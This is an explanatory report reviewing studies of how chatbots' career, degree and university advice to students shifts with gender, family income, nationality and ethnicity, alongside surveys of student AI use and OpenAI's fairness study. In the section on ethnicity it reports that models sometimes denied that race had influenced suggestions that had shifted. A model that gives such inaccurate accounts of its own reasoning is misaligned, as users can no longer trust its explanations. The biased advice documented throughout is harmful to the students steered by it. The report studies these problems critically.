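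Chatbots suggested health and care careers more to girls in the three newer tests, but the pattern was less clear in the oldest one. Due and Das found that Danish girls and boys got similar numbers of health suggestions. In Hindi, girls got more suggestions of both doctor and nurse. GPT-3.5 may have had a weaker association between women and care, or the open question may have given this association less chance to show. Dai and colleagues instead supplied a list in which half the options were caring fields.

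Results for the sciences are less consistent than for engineering. In Catalan, girls got more science suggestions than boys. Dai and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with mathematics, astronomy and physics leaning towards men more strongly than mechanics or automation did. The results differ possibly because Due and Das's science category includes marine and wildlife biologists, whom a model may associate with girls through animals and nature. A single "STEM gap" can therefore hide differences in opposite directions.

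Some patterns come only from Due and Das, mostly because the other teams didn't use the same categories. Girls got more suggestions in art and writing in all four languages, and more involving animals and the environment in every language except Hindi, where such jobs hardly came up. Boys got more in sport. Among 10-year-olds, only girls got law as a suggestion, contrary to the usual stereotype of a prestigious profession. By age 15, law was fairly even between girls and boys.

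None of the three tests with figures for engineering found that chatbots suggested it more to girls than to boys overall, but an individual model could still do so. Dai and colleagues combine two models in their main results, and LLYC's career figures combine five, so the averages could hide a model with no gap or the opposite one. LLYC does compare models on how often they mention clothes and fashion. The open models, Llama and Mistral, did so about twice as often to girls as to boys, a wider gap than in the commercial models. Given that difference, models may well differ in their career suggestions too.

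### Doctor or nurse?

In one of Plan International's examples, a girl gets "nurse" where a boy gets "doctor". Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same substitution in the pair of Italian lists. This steers girls towards a job in the same field with shorter training and usually lower pay.

The larger tests don't support it as a general rule. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-chat ranked clinical medicine higher for women than for men, by nearly as much as they did nursing. Among careers, they ranked both doctor and nurse higher for women, though the difference was about half as large for doctor. Dai and colleagues thus found that the models favoured women for the whole caring field, including its best-paid profession.

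Due and Das found only small differences in English, where boys got slightly more suggestions of doctor and girls slightly more of nurse. In Catalan, these differences were reversed. Together with the Hindi results, this suggests that the split between doctor and nurse seems to occur in certain models in certain languages. Plan International may have found one such case, but confirming that would require numbers.

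The medical specialties suggested to girls and boys may also differ. In English, medical specialists came up about equally often for 10-year-old girls and boys, and most were paediatricians or surgeons. Paediatricians made up 13 of the 24 specialist suggestions for girls but only 3 of about 25 for boys. A gap that wide would be unusual by chance alone, but it is one of many comparisons in the study and involves only 16 paediatricians, so the finding needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

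In Hindi, girls were much more likely to get the suggestion "teacher" and boys "professor". This is probably the clearest difference in status that Due and Das found, since both jobs involve teaching but differ in rank. The difference did not appear consistently in the other three languages.

LLYC also reports that, when asked whether one can make money doing what one loves, the models suggested options such as graphic design or an online business to boys, and content about fashion and urban dance or collaborations with brands to girls. LLYC describes the boys' options as solid and the girls' as volatile, although freelance graphic design may also be volatile. The models brought up entrepreneurship and independence much more often with boys. LLYC's findings come from one report, and the quoted answers are individual examples. On pay, TNW (2025) reported advice that differed by $120,000 a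 year between prompts two letters apart, and Demokraatti reported that ChatGPT 5.3 encouraged boys to ask for higher salaries than girls.

### A different tone

Two students can receive the same suggestion with different encouragement. Most of the early ChatGPT answers opened with a reminder that the possibilities were endless. Due and Das quote such lines from answers to both a girl and a boy, but the lists still differed. They scored only the job titles, so they did not count any differences in the descriptions below them.

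LLYC found that the models encouraged young women to enter STEM. Answers to women interested in these careers were up to 1,000 characters longer than the rest because the models added warnings and advice on resilience. About one in ten supportive remarks to women leaders presented them as a pioneer or a role model. LLYC argues that this wording implies a young woman will be an outsider. Some students might take it that way and be deterred, while others would be glad to know what to expect and how to handle it. LLYC did not test how readers react.

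A fair comparison would be a young man who asks about becoming a nurse. If he also got warnings, the models would be responding to the user's being in a minority, not specifically to women. LLYC came close to this comparison by asking about environments where a person is in the minority. In about nine out of ten cases the answers for women described a workplace, while those for men described hobbies such as dancing, sewing or gardening. The models seem to have rarely described a man who is outnumbered at work, although this is normal in nursing and primary teaching.

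The models also addressed women more warmly and men more directly, according to LLYC. Phrases such as "I understand you" were 2.5 times as common in answers to women, while men got more instructions. These figures cover questions about relationships and self-esteem as well as careers. Advice on a break-up would contain more sympathy than advice on engineering degrees, so the difference may be smaller for career questions. Outside careers, Plan International's test found that ChatGPT sometimes warned girls about eating disorders when they asked about weight or health, but never warned boys. It also recommended walking and dancing more often to girls, and strength training more often to boys.

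Dai and colleagues provide the only other figures on wording in career advice. The models they tested had to justify their three highest-ranked and three lowest-ranked majors. Words about social behaviour made up 5.6% of the reasons for women's top three and 3.3% for men's. Words about emotion were also more common for women, and the reasons for men scored slightly higher on analytical language.

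But the women's top three also contained more caring majors. An explanation of why nursing suits someone will mention helping people more often than an explanation of why aeronautics does, whoever is asking. The same problem affects the reasons given for the lowest-ranked majors, which used social words more often for men. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rule men out for lacking social qualities. But caring majors were also at the bottom of men's lists more often, which could also explain the difference. Comparing the reasons given to a woman and a man for the same major, in the same place on the list, would separate the two explanations.

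## What changes when ethnicity, nationality or family income is mentioned?

Students rarely tell a chatbot only their gender. A student asking about degrees may also mention that she needs a visa or that her parents can't pay the fees. Researchers have tested the effect of such details with the same matched-prompt method, and in several tests nationality or family income changed the answers more than gender did.

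### Early tests of GPT-3.5

Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off in the United States and might have to return to a particular country. They used three wordings of the request and tried 20 nationalities, each with "he" and with "she". In two of the wordings, GPT-3.5 suggested software and engineering jobs in over 90% of answers for every nationality except Mexican. For Mexicans, the share was under 15% in all three. The median salary of the suggested jobs was about $30,000 for Mexicans and at least $85,000 for everyone else. Gender mattered less than nationality, though in two wordings driving and warehouse jobs came up over 20 percentage points more often for men.

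In the control condition, where the prompt named no country, the median salary was only $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women, much closer to the Mexican figure than to the others. But that prompt also left out the sentence about having to leave the United States. The sentence may have pushed the model towards skilled jobs for which an employer could sponsor a visa, though it would then be unclear why it didn't do so for Mexicans. Because the control differs from the other prompts in more than one detail, it can't show which nationalities the model's advice favours.

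In *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations*, Zheng (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for ten majors and varied the student's test score, gender, race and economic status. For students with mid-range test scores, a measure of how much STEM the list contained was 0.98 for male students, 0.77 for female students and 0.51 for LGBTQ+ students. The measure was about three times as high for an average Asian student as for an average African American student. The gender differences disappeared among students in the top fifth and bottom tenth of test scores, but lists for economically disadvantaged students contained less STEM at every score level.

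Zheng interprets these ratios as chances of being offered a STEM major, which is doubtful. By the published formula, a list with STEM majors in the first eight places would score 5.2, and one of Zheng's sample lists looks like that. Values below 1 must therefore be on a different scale. The order of the groups is probably still informative, as is the finding that gender made little difference when marks were very high or very low.

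### Most suggestions lead to Britain and America

*Where Should I Study?* varies gender, nationality and economic class together. Its 360 invented students cover every combination of three genders (male, female and transgender), three economic classes and 40 nationalities. Each is about to finish a first degree and asks for three universities, with master's programmes, where they would have a good chance of admission. Three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, answered every prompt ten times. All three are free to download and much smaller than the models behind the best-known chatbots. The paper's summary reports over 25,000 suggestions, but its appendix lists about 31,000 for the basic prompt alone.

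Depending on the model, between 52% and 80% of the suggestions were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. Llama named the most different universities, 481, while Gemma named only 96. Of the about 46 Indian universities in the international ranking the study used, Llama suggested one and the other two models suggested none.

A list full of British and American universities can be reasonable for an Indian applicant, since many students who want a master's look abroad and these students hadn't said they wanted to stay near home. But it is a poor default for anyone who can't get a visa or afford the fees, and such a student may not realise how much the list leaves out.

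Asking for universities that were accessible from the student's region helped only a little. The models suggested more universities in Nigeria and Ghana, but South African universities no longer appeared in any of the three models' results, and India and Brazil still scored zero on the study's measure of how well a model covers a country's universities. The suggested universities also ranked much lower on average. The models seem to have too little information about universities in some countries for a better prompt to fix the problem.

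### Family income

All three models suggested less prestigious universities to students who described their financial background as "low-class". The study converts each university's place in the ranking into a score between 0 and 1. Mistral's suggestions averaged 0.96 for high-class students and 0.57 for low-class ones, equivalent to about 44th and 513th in the world. Universities outside the top 1,200 score zero, so the low-class average may combine famous universities with unranked ones. The gap was smaller for Llama, at roughly 116th against 249th.

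Some of this could be sensible, since a student who mentions money may want a cheaper university. But the students asked where they had a good chance of acceptance, and family income is not a measure of their academic record. Expensive universities may also offer scholarships that a poorer student would want to hear about. The study can't show whether the suggestions for poorer students were affordable, because it measures accessibility by the distance between capital cities, not by fees.

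The largest test of models as school advisers found the same tilt in newer systems. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini Flash 3.5 and two versions of DeepSeek v3.2. They wrote short case descriptions of American school pupils and changed only the label for the pupil. There were 15 labels:

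- "a student", which served as the control condition
- eight combinations of race and gender, such as an Asian girl or a Hispanic boy
- four economic levels, from low-income to affluent
- two immigrant backgrounds

Each of the 15 labels appeared at nine levels of detail in ten situations, such as course placement or planning for life after school. With ten versions of each description and three questions per situation, each model gave 40,500 answers, for a total of 243,000 across six models.

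Every question had four possible answers, scored from 1 to 4. On a pupil's future, for example, 1 meant a job in the service industry and 4 a professional career. When the description gave only the income label, the models rated low-income pupils 0.59 points below the control in planning for life after school, and affluent pupils 0.39 above it. That gap of 0.98 is nearly a third of the 3-point range. In college counselling, where the answers to one question ranged from going straight to work to attending a good university, low-income pupils were rated 0.42 below the control and affluent pupils 0.47 above it.

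A lower forecast for low-income pupils may be accurate on average, because they face more obstacles, but it is still bad advice for a pupil who could overcome them with some encouragement. The scores also combine forecasts with judgements of the pupil's potential, which a model should not infer from family income.

The system prompt told the models that they were school counsellors with 15 years of experience and had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't ask about marks, mention financial aid or say that they knew too little to judge. A pupil who asks a chatbot directly would instead get several paragraphs and probably some encouragement, and the Italian tests showed how much the way of asking can matter. The gap of 0.98 is therefore a better guide to what might happen if a school used a model to sort pupils than to what a teenager would read at home.

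Income also made more difference than gender in tests of how models explain schoolwork. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) had four models explain science and mathematics problems to Indian and American students with different backgrounds, and measured how difficult the language was. All four models wrote simpler explanations for low-income students. With GPT-4o mini, the gap on one set of problems was 0.43 school grades for Indian students and 0.61 for American ones. Gender, race and caste mostly made no significant difference on their own. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) also found the most bias for income and disability and the least for gender and race. Explaining schoolwork is different from giving career advice, and a simpler explanation may be easier to learn from. But if a model associates poverty with weaker ability when it explains physics, the same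 association may well affect the degrees it suggests.

### Ethnicity and immigrant background

Ethnicity had less consistent effects than income, and some favoured groups that teachers tend to underestimate. In college counselling, Adamczyk and colleagues found that the models rated Asian girls 0.36 points above the control when given no other information about the pupil, and African American girls 0.37 above it. The models also predicted that Asian parents would be more involved in their children's schooling, which matches a common stereotype of Asian families as hard-working and ambitious.

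The result for African American girls contrasts with research on teachers, who tend to expect less of Black pupils than their work justifies. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that training to remove bias has overcorrected. This result and Zheng's finding could both be true, though they seem opposed, because the two tests measured different things. A model could recommend a good university to an African American girl and still suggest fewer STEM subjects for her to study there.

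When a prompt described a pupil only as coming from an immigrant family, the models rated the pupil 0.34 points below the control on whether they belonged in a gifted programme. They rated Hispanic boys 0.28 points below the control for gifted programmes and 0.36 below it for extracurricular activities. These ratings aren't career advice, but gifted programmes often lead to advanced courses, so a low rating could affect later choices.

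The most puzzling result was that when a description was vaguely negative, calling a pupil inconsistent and sometimes disengaged, the models rated nearly every labelled group higher than plain "a student". In planning for life after school, for instance, Asian girls scored 0.62 points above this control and African American girls 0.50. The models may have avoided agreeing with criticism of a minority pupil, but ratings rose for all the racial groups in the test, including White pupils, so part of the effect probably comes from having a label at all.

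Comparing two labels with each other is therefore safer than comparing either with the unlabelled control. The gap between low-income and affluent pupils is between two labelled groups, so it meets this standard. The advantage of African American girls over the unlabelled control is harder to interpret.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, studied what happens when students mention their own race. They asked seven models to suggest American universities and checked what share of the students at those universities were of the user's race. For White users, the share was about the same whether or not the prompt revealed their race. For Black users of GPT-4o, it averaged 9% when the prompt gave no clue to their race and 28% in conversations where the model later acknowledged that race had played a part.

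Much of that shift may be welcome. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" has asked the model to take race into account, and might be glad to hear about historically Black universities. But the suggestions also changed, though by less, when a student merely mentioned volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities, without asking the model to consider race. The list given when race is left out isn't neutral either, because it is close to the one that White students get.

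The models also gave different reasons, emphasising STEM programmes to students who said they were Asian and agricultural programmes to students who said they were Black. The emphasis on agriculture may come partly from the names of historically Black universities, several of which include the word "agricultural".

After each list, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model whether race had influenced it. All seven models sometimes answered no when the suggestions for Black, Hispanic or Asian users had shifted. These shifts were often small. For Black users of GPT-4o, for example, the share was 11% instead of 9%. Still, a model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of what influenced it, and a girl who asks whether her gender affected a list of degrees may get an equally unreliable answer.

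### How much do details about the student help?

The largest differences in the counselling test come from prompts that gave only the label and nothing else about the pupil. Across all levels of detail, only 111 of 756 comparisons with the control (14.7%) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 38 at the usual 5% threshold, but Adamczyk and colleagues corrected for this, so most of the 111 should be real effects. In the other comparisons, any effect was too small or too variable for the test to detect.

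The average size of the differences from the control, regardless of direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 points with concrete measures such as marks and attendance. The drop was greatest for the economic labels.

| Labels | Little or vague information | Concrete measures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Economic level | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Race and gender | 0.15 | 0.06 |

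Chance alone keeps such an average above zero, as it does the Earth Mover's Distance, so the remaining 0.07 may include little real bias. A pupil who reports an average mark of 2.8 out of 4 and 88% attendance should get much the same rating whatever her parents earn.

This makes sense if the model relies on the label only when it has no better information. A less reassuring possibility is that, once the marks are known, nearly all the answers may settle on the same letter, so a slight preference no longer changes the choice. The preference would then stay hidden, as in the biographies that Yang and colleagues used, and could reappear in an open list of degrees.

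The bias also reversed in some cases, which the average doesn't show. When the description was positive but vague, the models were more likely to blame a pupil's struggles on a lack of effort if the pupil came from an immigrant family (-0.25). When the description gave more information, in this case average marks, they were more sympathetic to the same pupil than to the control (+0.30), so the bias changed direction but did not shrink.

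Detail also did not help equally with every model. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled pupils 0.29 points above the control when it was given average marks. Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between economic levels. GPT-5.2 had the least bias overall, with no significant difference for 13 of the 14 labels. Such differences among models released at around the same time suggest that developers can do a good deal to reduce bias.

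The evidence is more mixed on whether adding detail to a prompt changes how gender affects the field suggested. Due and Das found that when a prompt named a favourite subject, every suggestion related to it. In *Where Should I Study?*, however, women and transgender students still got social-policy suggestions when the prompt mentioned an engineering background, a distinction and excellent internships.

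That study used small models from 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the difference. The difference may also arise because marks and interests give a chatbot different information. Marks show how well a pupil is doing, which is most of what the counselling questions asked, but a girl's top marks in every subject give very little indication of whether she would prefer physics or psychology. No test has yet combined gender, marks and interests in requests to the newest chatbots, so it is unclear how much their suggestions still depend on gender when they have all this information.

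### Gender in combination with other traits

Testing one trait at a time can miss a bias. Suppose a model suggests engineering to 60% of men and 40% of women from one country, and to 40% of men and 60% of women from another. If all four groups are the same size, the model suggests engineering to half of the men, half of the women and half of the people from each country. Testing gender or nationality alone would show no difference, despite a gap of 20 percentage points between men and women in each country.

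In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) found biases of this kind in a much larger version of the test with the laid-off friend. They sent Llama models 300,000 prompts in English, Spanish and German, covering 25 countries and four sets of pronouns, two of them non-binary. Some models that looked fairly balanced on gender or country alone still suggested low-status jobs for women and non-binary people from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco, and high-status jobs for Western men.

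Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, gave the most even results. It is also the model most like a chatbot that students would use. The worst combinations came from models without that training, so those results probably overstate the bias a student would see. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues also count any departure from an equal spread of jobs as bias, and they acknowledge that a model might do better to ask about the person's qualifications first.

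Mentioning nationality along with gender can also reverse the usual stereotype. In the 2023 test by Salinas and colleagues, GPT-3.5 suggested software jobs about equally often to men and women of most nationalities. Among Mexicans, it suggested them more often to women, and in some cases only to women. But it suggested such jobs in fewer than 15 of the 100 answers for Mexicans in each wording, so this result depends on a small number of answers.

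The results for master's applicants also suggest that gender may have a different effect when combined with other traits. When the prompt mentioned only gender, Mistral's most frequent programme was computer science for both men and women. Llama's was computer science for men and data science for women, a difference that doesn't fit an obvious gender stereotype. The contrast between engineering and social policy appeared in the full profiles, which also included nationality and class. The most frequent programme is a crude measure, though, and there may have been differences further down the lists.

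Transgender students fared worst even when the prompt mentioned only gender. Llama and Gemma most often suggested gender studies to them, and Mistral suggested social work. These models apparently treated a student's identity as an academic interest. A student who mentions that she is transgender because she wants a welcoming campus would be pointed to a subject she hadn't asked about.

When researchers combine several disadvantages, the gaps can become very wide. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models what salary a job applicant should request. The models recommended significantly higher salaries for a "male Asian expatriate" than for a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. A large gap was expected because the researchers had chosen the traits with the highest and lowest average recommended salaries in earlier tests. The comparison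 doesn't show how much of the gap is due to gender, or whether the combined effect is larger than the separate effects added together.

Gupta and colleagues report that traits had larger effects in combination than their separate effects would add up to. Explanations for their most and least privileged profiles differed by 2.55 grade levels in complexity, several times the gap for income alone. But these profiles also differed in disability, type of college and, in India, the language of schooling, all of which had clearer effects than gender. A girl from a poor family may get much simpler explanations than a boy from a rich one, mostly because her family is poor.

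It is hard to say whether the same holds for career advice, because the counselling test mentions gender only in combination with race. It has no label such as "a girl" or "a low-income girl". African American girls got a significant advantage in college counselling and Hispanic boys a significant disadvantage for gifted programmes, but that doesn't prove that African American boys or Hispanic girls would be treated differently. Showing that would require comparing the girls and boys of each group directly.

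Few students would list their gender, ethnicity and family income in a single message, but Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that they don't need to if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. The same memory might also include a student's marks, favourite subjects and unfinished robotics project, which would be a better basis for advice.

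## How often do students meet such advice in ordinary use?

In the tests described so far, researchers wrote the questions and invented the students. A real student gets gender-dependent advice only if she asks a chatbot about her future, the chatbot has some cue to her gender, and her question is open enough for that cue to affect the answer.

### From homework help to choosing a course

Most teenagers in recent surveys have used AI. Forrest (2026) reports in *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* that 60% of 2,087 UK teenagers currently use generative AI, and that 51% have used it for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023. EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* reports that 92% of 1,200 people aged 12 to 19 in Germany had used AI at least occasionally. Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026) puts the share above four in five among 3,000 American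 students in grades 7 to 12. The UK figure of 60% may be lower partly because it counts current users rather than everyone who has ever tried AI. HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) describes use among British undergraduates as near universal.

These figures are a poor measure of how often students seek career advice from chatbots, because a student who uses one every night to check her algebra may never ask it what to study. Two large surveys from late 2025 are better measures.

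*How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026) is an American survey of 5,095 high-school students by EAB, a company that sells recruitment services to colleges. It found that 89% had used AI tools and 46% had used them to gather information about colleges, up from 26% in spring 2025. The rise may be partly seasonal, since most of the students were in their final year and surveyed in October and November, when many are working on applications.

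*The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026) reports a survey by UCAS, which runs the UK's shared system for university applications. UCAS surveyed over 4,000 future applicants, current applicants and first-year students. It found that 88% had used AI, and that 48% of those AI users had used it to explore higher education. That is about 42% of all respondents.

Richards reports in *Three ways prospective students are using AI when applying to higher education* that 59% of those who explored higher education with AI used it to look into subject choices. That is about a quarter of everyone UCAS surveyed (0.88 × 0.48 × 0.59 = 0.25), and it is probably the best available estimate of how many applicants have asked AI the kind of question used in the laboratory tests. The estimate is on the high side, because "subject choices" includes students who have settled on law and want to know what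 the course covers. Careers ranked fourth among the topics, after courses, recommendations of universities and courses, and entry requirements.

Students who go abroad seem to have used AI less, at least until recently. O'Brien (2026), in *The ChatGPT Generation*, found that 17% of over 1,600 new international students in the US and UK had used AI in their initial search, with large differences by home country. According to ICEF Monitor (2026), 34% of those who had used it looked into career outcomes, which is about 6% of the whole group. These students were already enrolled by September 2025, so most must have searched well before the students in the other two surveys.

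The practice spread quickly in China. *How AI is changing the way China’s students select a university degree* (He, 2026) reports that millions of families turned to AI in the summer of 2026 for advice on choosing a degree. Parents often asked on their child's behalf, and a parent who types "my daughter" reveals a gender that the daughter might not have mentioned.

### Who is missing from the surveys

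Neither EAB nor UCAS breaks its figures down by gender. EAB's sample was 72% female, so its 46% figure mostly describes girls, but it doesn't show whether boys ask more or less than girls. Plan International found that girls and boys use AI equally often, though this finding covers AI use in general.

Both surveys also cover young people already thinking about university. There is no comparable figure for a 14-year-old choosing school subjects or a 16-year-old considering an apprenticeship, though these choices can be the hardest to undo.

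Some reports of AI's "influence" on students measure something other than chatbot advice. *How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026) cites research in which AI had influenced the decisions of nearly a quarter of students at international schools. But AI can influence a decision without giving any advice, as when a girl drops graphic design because she expects software to take over the work. Seith also reports growing anxiety among students about degrees that AI might make useless, and in EAB's survey 25% of students had stopped considering a major because of advances in AI.

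### Where chatbots rank among sources of advice

Few students turn to a chatbot first for information about a specific college. When EAB asked students to name up to two first points of contact, 7% named AI tools, behind online resources such as college websites (40%), search engines (26%), school staff and other school resources (14%) and family (9%), but ahead of friends (5%) and social media (4%). Chatbots probably play a larger role than this suggests at the earlier stage, when students don't yet have a college in mind.

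UCAS similarly found that even among students who had explored higher education with AI, only 13% began with a chatbot, while 43% began with a university's website. Richards reports that 13% trusted AI more than a teacher and 16% trusted it more than a parent or carer. Only 10% of AI users trusted it with important decisions.

AI can influence students' college choices even when it isn't their main source. In EAB's survey, a third of students said that research with AI had increased their interest in a college, and 18% had removed one from their list because of it. A quarter described an ongoing conversation with AI about their search. The share who consulted their parents for information about colleges fell from 73% in 2021 to 66% in 2025, though EAB suggests that parents had been unusually involved during the pandemic.

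Averages may also hide the students for whom a chatbot matters most. Education Week (2026) describes a worry that a student with little help from adults might give up on applying because of something a chatbot told them. An attentive counsellor may notice an odd suggestion from a chatbot.

### What ChatGPT knows about a young user

In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, a figure that does not count other gender cues. They also found that the name was the most common item in ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, though users could delete these memories or turn the feature off. Another chatbot, Pi, asked every user for a first name.

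Users can also write a short profile of themselves, which ChatGPT calls custom instructions. Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from memory as when it came from such a profile. One possible reason is that ChatGPT presented the profile to the model as irrelevant to 99% of requests, to be mentioned only when directly related. Career questions may well fall in the remaining 1%, however, since a good answer depends on who is asking.

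Some students ask the chatbot to use whatever it has stored about them. One girl aged 16 or 17 told UCAS she had asked, "Based on everything you know about me, where should I apply for university?" A student in EAB's survey reported a very similar request. The answer to the girl's question could draw on months of conversations about chemistry homework, which would be useful, but it could also draw on her gender, and she wouldn't see which had influenced it.

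OpenAI also estimates whether a user is a minor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of that model, describes stricter behaviour for anyone "known or predicted to be under 18". The tests of this behaviour cover six areas:

- sexual content
- self-harm
- eating disorders
- emotional reliance on the chatbot
- gore
- age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges

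Career advice and gender stereotypes are not among them.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT if I should get Botox* lists its features, including a study mode, homework reminders, prompts to take breaks and safeguards against harmful content. None of these seems likely to change which degrees the chatbot suggests to a girl. Under one rule in the system card, the model should encourage teenagers who seem to need more support to contact parents, teachers or counsellors, which might help a little.

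A gender gap in a chatbot's advice could widen if the chatbot has the user's age. In the Catalan lists that Due and Das collected, stating a higher age widened the gap. Nobody has published a test of whether an estimated age has the same effect.

### Names in real ChatGPT conversations

Only one large study has looked for gender stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers to real users' questions. Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, started with about 11 million messages that paying subscribers wrote in English between late 2023 and early January 2024. A language model sorted the messages by task, such as debugging code, writing a story or career advice. About 30% fitted one of 66 common tasks, and the researchers kept 1.1 million messages for analysis.

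They took the first message of each chat and had ChatGPT answer it again for users with different names. There were 15 women's names, such as Ashley and Jessica, and 15 men's names, such as Anthony and David. A second model, GPT-4o, then compared the answers in pairs. It saw the message and both answers but not the names, and it had three options:

1. Giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype.
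2. Giving the first answer to a man and the second to a woman would be a harmful stereotype.
3. Neither would be.

The model was instructed to pick the third option when the differences were minor. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, in case it favoured whichever answer came first.

The researchers then checked these verdicts against the names. If the woman had received the stereotypically female answer, the pair counted as a stereotype. If she had received the stereotypically male one, it counted as a reverse stereotype. Subtracting one from the other cancels out the differences due to chance:

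Net rate = share of pairs with a stereotype − share of pairs with a reverse stereotype

For GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's most widely used model, reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes. At that ratio, a net rate of 1% would mean roughly 11 stereotypes and one reverse stereotype in every 1,000 pairs. If names made no difference, the two would be equally common, so most of the few stereotypes that did occur were not due to chance.

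Across a random sample of chats, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. The rate varied by task and was highest for writing stories, where the model has the most freedom. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, exceeded 2% on that task. The other five (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini) stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks, including career advice.

The study also compared four models before and after their final training on rated answers. It used 19 tasks, including career advice, chosen because they showed bias and covered a range of subjects. The finished models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less bias. This is good evidence that such training reduces stereotypes that a grader would notice, though less obvious ones can remain, as they did in the hiring tests.

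OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the public, reports that the grading model agreed with human raters on gender more than 90% of the time. That figure comes from 52 pairs of answers, which the researchers selected to cover the full range from no stereotype to an extreme one. The summary describes the main result both as about 0.1% of all cases and as less than 1% of the differences that names cause, which are not the same measure. The study's formula divides by all pairs, including those in which both users got identical answers.

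### What the study found in career advice

Eloundou and colleagues also used the grading model to compare style. In career advice from GPT-4o mini, it rated the answer to the woman more personable in 52.1% of pairs and the answer to the man more detailed in 51.7%, where 50% would mean no difference. These gaps are too small for any single user to notice, and they may be exaggerated, because human raters' judgments of style often differed from the model's. LLYC also reported warmer answers to women, but with a much larger difference.

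A smaller experiment replaced the name with a direct statement, such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." Stereotypes were less common than with names. This fits Gao and Kreiss's suspicion that models answer more carefully when a prompt makes gender prominent. It also suggests that a student who never mentions her gender, but whose name is in the chatbot's memory, may get a more stereotyped answer than one who states it. The same experiment tried profiles that mentioned a hearing or visual impairment. Bias related to these impairments was generally small but noticeably larger in career advice, so models do react to personal traits when giving such advice.

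OpenAI said in 2024 that it had added the test to its standard evaluations, and its 2026 system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 still include an evaluation of "first-person fairness", its term for fairness towards the person using the chatbot. No other company or research group has published a comparable study of career advice in real conversations.

### Why these rates look so much lower than the laboratory results

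A rate below 1% can be consistent with tests in which every model shifted its suggestions, because the two kinds of study count different things.

| | OpenAI's study | Matched-prompt tests of career advice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Whatever subscribers asked, on any subject | One open question about degrees or jobs |
| What counts | Pairs that a grader finds harmful, minus reverse cases | Any shift in the fields suggested |
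| Information about the user | Whatever the real message contained, plus a name | Usually little beyond a gender cue |

The user's gender is irrelevant to most messages sent to ChatGPT. Eloundou and colleagues quote a user who asked "What is 44:4", and the finished model answered 11 whether the user was named Melissa or Anthony. Such messages lower the overall rate of answers that differ by gender.

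The rate for career advice alone avoids most of this problem, but the task still covers many kinds of request. Some users presumably want to know how to ask for a promotion or whether to accept an offer, and few would write only that they have no idea what to study. In the Italian results for first-person prompts, Benedetto and colleagues found a shift equivalent to a first-place STEM degree dropping out of one list in ten. If a grader called every one of those cases a harmful stereotype, the net rate would be 10%. If one career request in 20 was as open-ended as those prompts and the other 19 showed no bias, the rate for the whole task would be 10% ÷ 20 = 0.5%, below OpenAI's 1%. The one in 20 is a guess, but the calculation shows that both results can be true.

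The grader's threshold lowers the rate further. If a woman's list has three STEM jobs and a man's has four, a count always records the gap, but a grader told to ignore minor differences may well find both lists reasonable. On the other hand, a count of STEM degrees misses a switch from medicine to nursing, which a grader would probably catch. Real messages also tend to contain more about the user than test prompts do, and models showed less bias when they had detailed descriptions of a pupil.

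OpenAI's rate is the better guide for an adult subscriber with an ordinary question about work, and it suggests that blatant stereotypes were already rare in 2024. The laboratory tests are closer to the situation of a 16-year-old who asks what she should become. Neither source matches her situation exactly, since few subscribers were likely to be school pupils and the students invented for the tests had no history with the chatbot.

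### What only the companies can see

Nobody outside the chatbot companies knows how many teenagers ask chatbots about careers, what the chatbots have stored about them, or which fields the chatbots suggest to girls and to boys. Surveys rely on what students remember and are willing to report. Public collections of chats, such as WildChat and LMSYS, are poorly suited to finding out what 16-year-olds ask.

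Outsiders can't fully repeat OpenAI's study either. The messages are private, so Eloundou and colleagues couldn't release them. They published the instructions needed to imitate a ChatGPT user with a name in the profile, but at the time there was no way to exactly imitate the memory feature, for which they had found the higher rates.

OpenAI now predicts which users are under 18. It could in principle report how often career suggestions to those users change depending on whether the name is a girl's or a boy's, and in which direction. Privacy needn't prevent this, since the 2024 study reported results by task without revealing any private chat.

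Even the company couldn't measure everything. Eloundou and colleagues replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. Career advice often develops over many messages, and a small gender difference in the first list of suggestions could grow if the student asks more about them or disappear if she rejects them. The chat also wouldn't show which option she finally chose, because it ends before she fills in an application.

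## Does slanted advice change what students write or choose?

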